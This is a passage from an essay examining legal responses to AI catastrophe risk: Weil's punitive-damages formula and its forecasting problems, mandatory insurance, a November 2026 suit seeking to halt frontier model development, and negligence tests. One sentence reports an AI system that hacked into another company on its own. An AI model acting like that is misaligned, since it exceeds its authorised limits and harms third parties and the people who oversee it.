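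Weil, a law professor, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so each of the hundred would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

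His general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

S is the claimant's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the claimant's own loss, and C_T is the total harm the company could be expected to cause and pay for. The last fraction, E_P ÷ E_A, compares how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe with the average for all the harms the company could pay for. E_P is 1 if precautions that halved the risk of the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. E_A is the average of these values. In the clinical trial, S is $2 billion × ($100,000 ÷ $10 million) × 1 = $20 million.

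The example works only if the accident was certain to happen. Suppose its chance was 10% when the company deployed the system. The expected compensable harm is then $1 million, and the formula gives $200 million per participant, or $20 billion in all. Weil suggests that juries could use the harm the system has actually done, which would bring the award back to $2 billion. But a company with a 10% chance of paying $2 billion expects to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

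Estimating N is even harder. Weil suggests testing whether a model can cause particular kinds of catastrophe and whether it would be inclined to, then adding up the expected harm. Forecasters who differ by a factor of 100 on the risk of catastrophe would differ by the same factor on the damages. In the clinical trial case, the award would be $200 million if an expert witness estimated 0.02% instead of 0.2%, and $20 billion if another estimated 2%.

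Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem, but replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody writes it down. He adds that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But his formula limits that advantage. N is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the system, and he says the accident should not change the probability assigned to that risk. The accident can only help experts choose which dangers to examine.

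Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges that no court has based them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. He also wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. He answers the objection that strict liability would hold back innovation by arguing that it discourages only systems whose risks outweigh their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly.

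The proposal also depends on small accidents coming before large ones. If companies don't expect small accidents first, they have little to fear from punitive damages. They might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the underlying danger, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. Weil agrees that both could happen. He addresses the second problem with the E_P term, which reduces damages for accidents that have little to do with the catastrophe, but nobody knows how to measure that term either.

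The proposal is poorly suited to slow harms. Weil prefers a tax to lawsuits for climate change because emissions are easy to measure but individual injuries are hard to trace. He prefers lawsuits for AI because he expects its harms to be concentrated and traceable. A gradual loss of reasoning skills across a generation is hard both to measure at the source and to trace, so neither a tax nor lawsuits would suit it well.

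### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough money to do without it would not be allowed to deploy. This would put a price on the risk before anyone gets hurt and give an insurer with its own money at stake a say in deployment.

The insurer has to forecast the risk to set that price. If a $1 billion claim has a yearly chance of between 0.1% and 10%, the expected yearly cost is between $1 million and $100 million. An insurer that can't narrow this range will charge a price near the top or refuse coverage. Some insurers can now refuse easily by using standard clauses from the data company Verisk, available since January 2026, that exclude generative AI from American general liability policies. These clauses suggest that insurers find the risk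 hard to price, but not necessarily that they think it is large.

Premiums may also be a poor measure of slow harm. Many liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year, so a premium paid in 2027 would hardly reflect injuries that pupils discover in 2056. Other policies cover injuries that happen during the year, however late the claim. Insurers that sold such policies to asbestos companies were still paying claims decades later, and they have good reason to avoid taking on similar liabilities with AI.

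Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability, which makes developers pay for more harm, could raise the cost of insurance and so hurt the people it is meant to help. For example, if the premium added $20 a year to the price of an AI tutor, some families who would have benefited from it might go without.

The United States took a different approach to nuclear power in 1957, when it required operators to buy insurance and limited their liability beyond that coverage. Weil opposes copying this for AI. He argues that AI developers should bear the full risk because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, whereas regulators do know how to make a nuclear plant safe. Even with unlimited liability, though, insurance premiums leave out any loss too large for the insurer to pay.

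### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

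An order to stop would avoid some of the problems with damages, since it could come before a catastrophe and wouldn't depend on the companies' ability to pay. But the court would have to act largely on a forecast. The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings, and Swenson mentions a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That is an awkward admission for Anthropic, but it is one person's forecast of how AI's future will turn out, and it doesn't show how much safer the world would be if these five companies stopped while others carried on.

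Documented incidents are stronger evidence. In July, for instance, an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. A court can examine what happened, who was harmed and which precautions would have prevented it. Such incidents could justify an order to fix a particular failure, but halting all new models would need much more justification.

### Which legal uses the evidence supports

Setting damages in proportion to a forecast catastrophe requires better forecasts than anyone can make today. An award that could be $200 million or $20 billion depending on the expert gives a developer little guidance about how careful to be. A person who reasons poorly at 35 also usually could not win compensation for it, because R will rarely be above 2 and the deadline for suing may have passed.

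Courts can assign liability more easily for injuries that appear within a few years, especially when a claimant has medical records and logs of how she used the system. They can also use average effects when a government sues for harm to its whole population, since the government may not have to prove which individuals were harmed. If the ministry introduced the tutor in randomly chosen schools first and found that it added $300 per pupil to the cost of mental health care, a court could calculate a cost of $300 million for a million pupils without estimating R for any one of them.

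Long-range forecasts are most useful for deciding whether a developer should have tested for a danger. On one common view of negligence, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose testing an AI tutor would cost $1 million and would prevent $500 million of harm if the tutor weakens students' reasoning. The test is worth running if the chance that the tutor does so is above 0.2%. Two experts who put that chance at 0.5% and 50% would both have told the developer to run the test, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.
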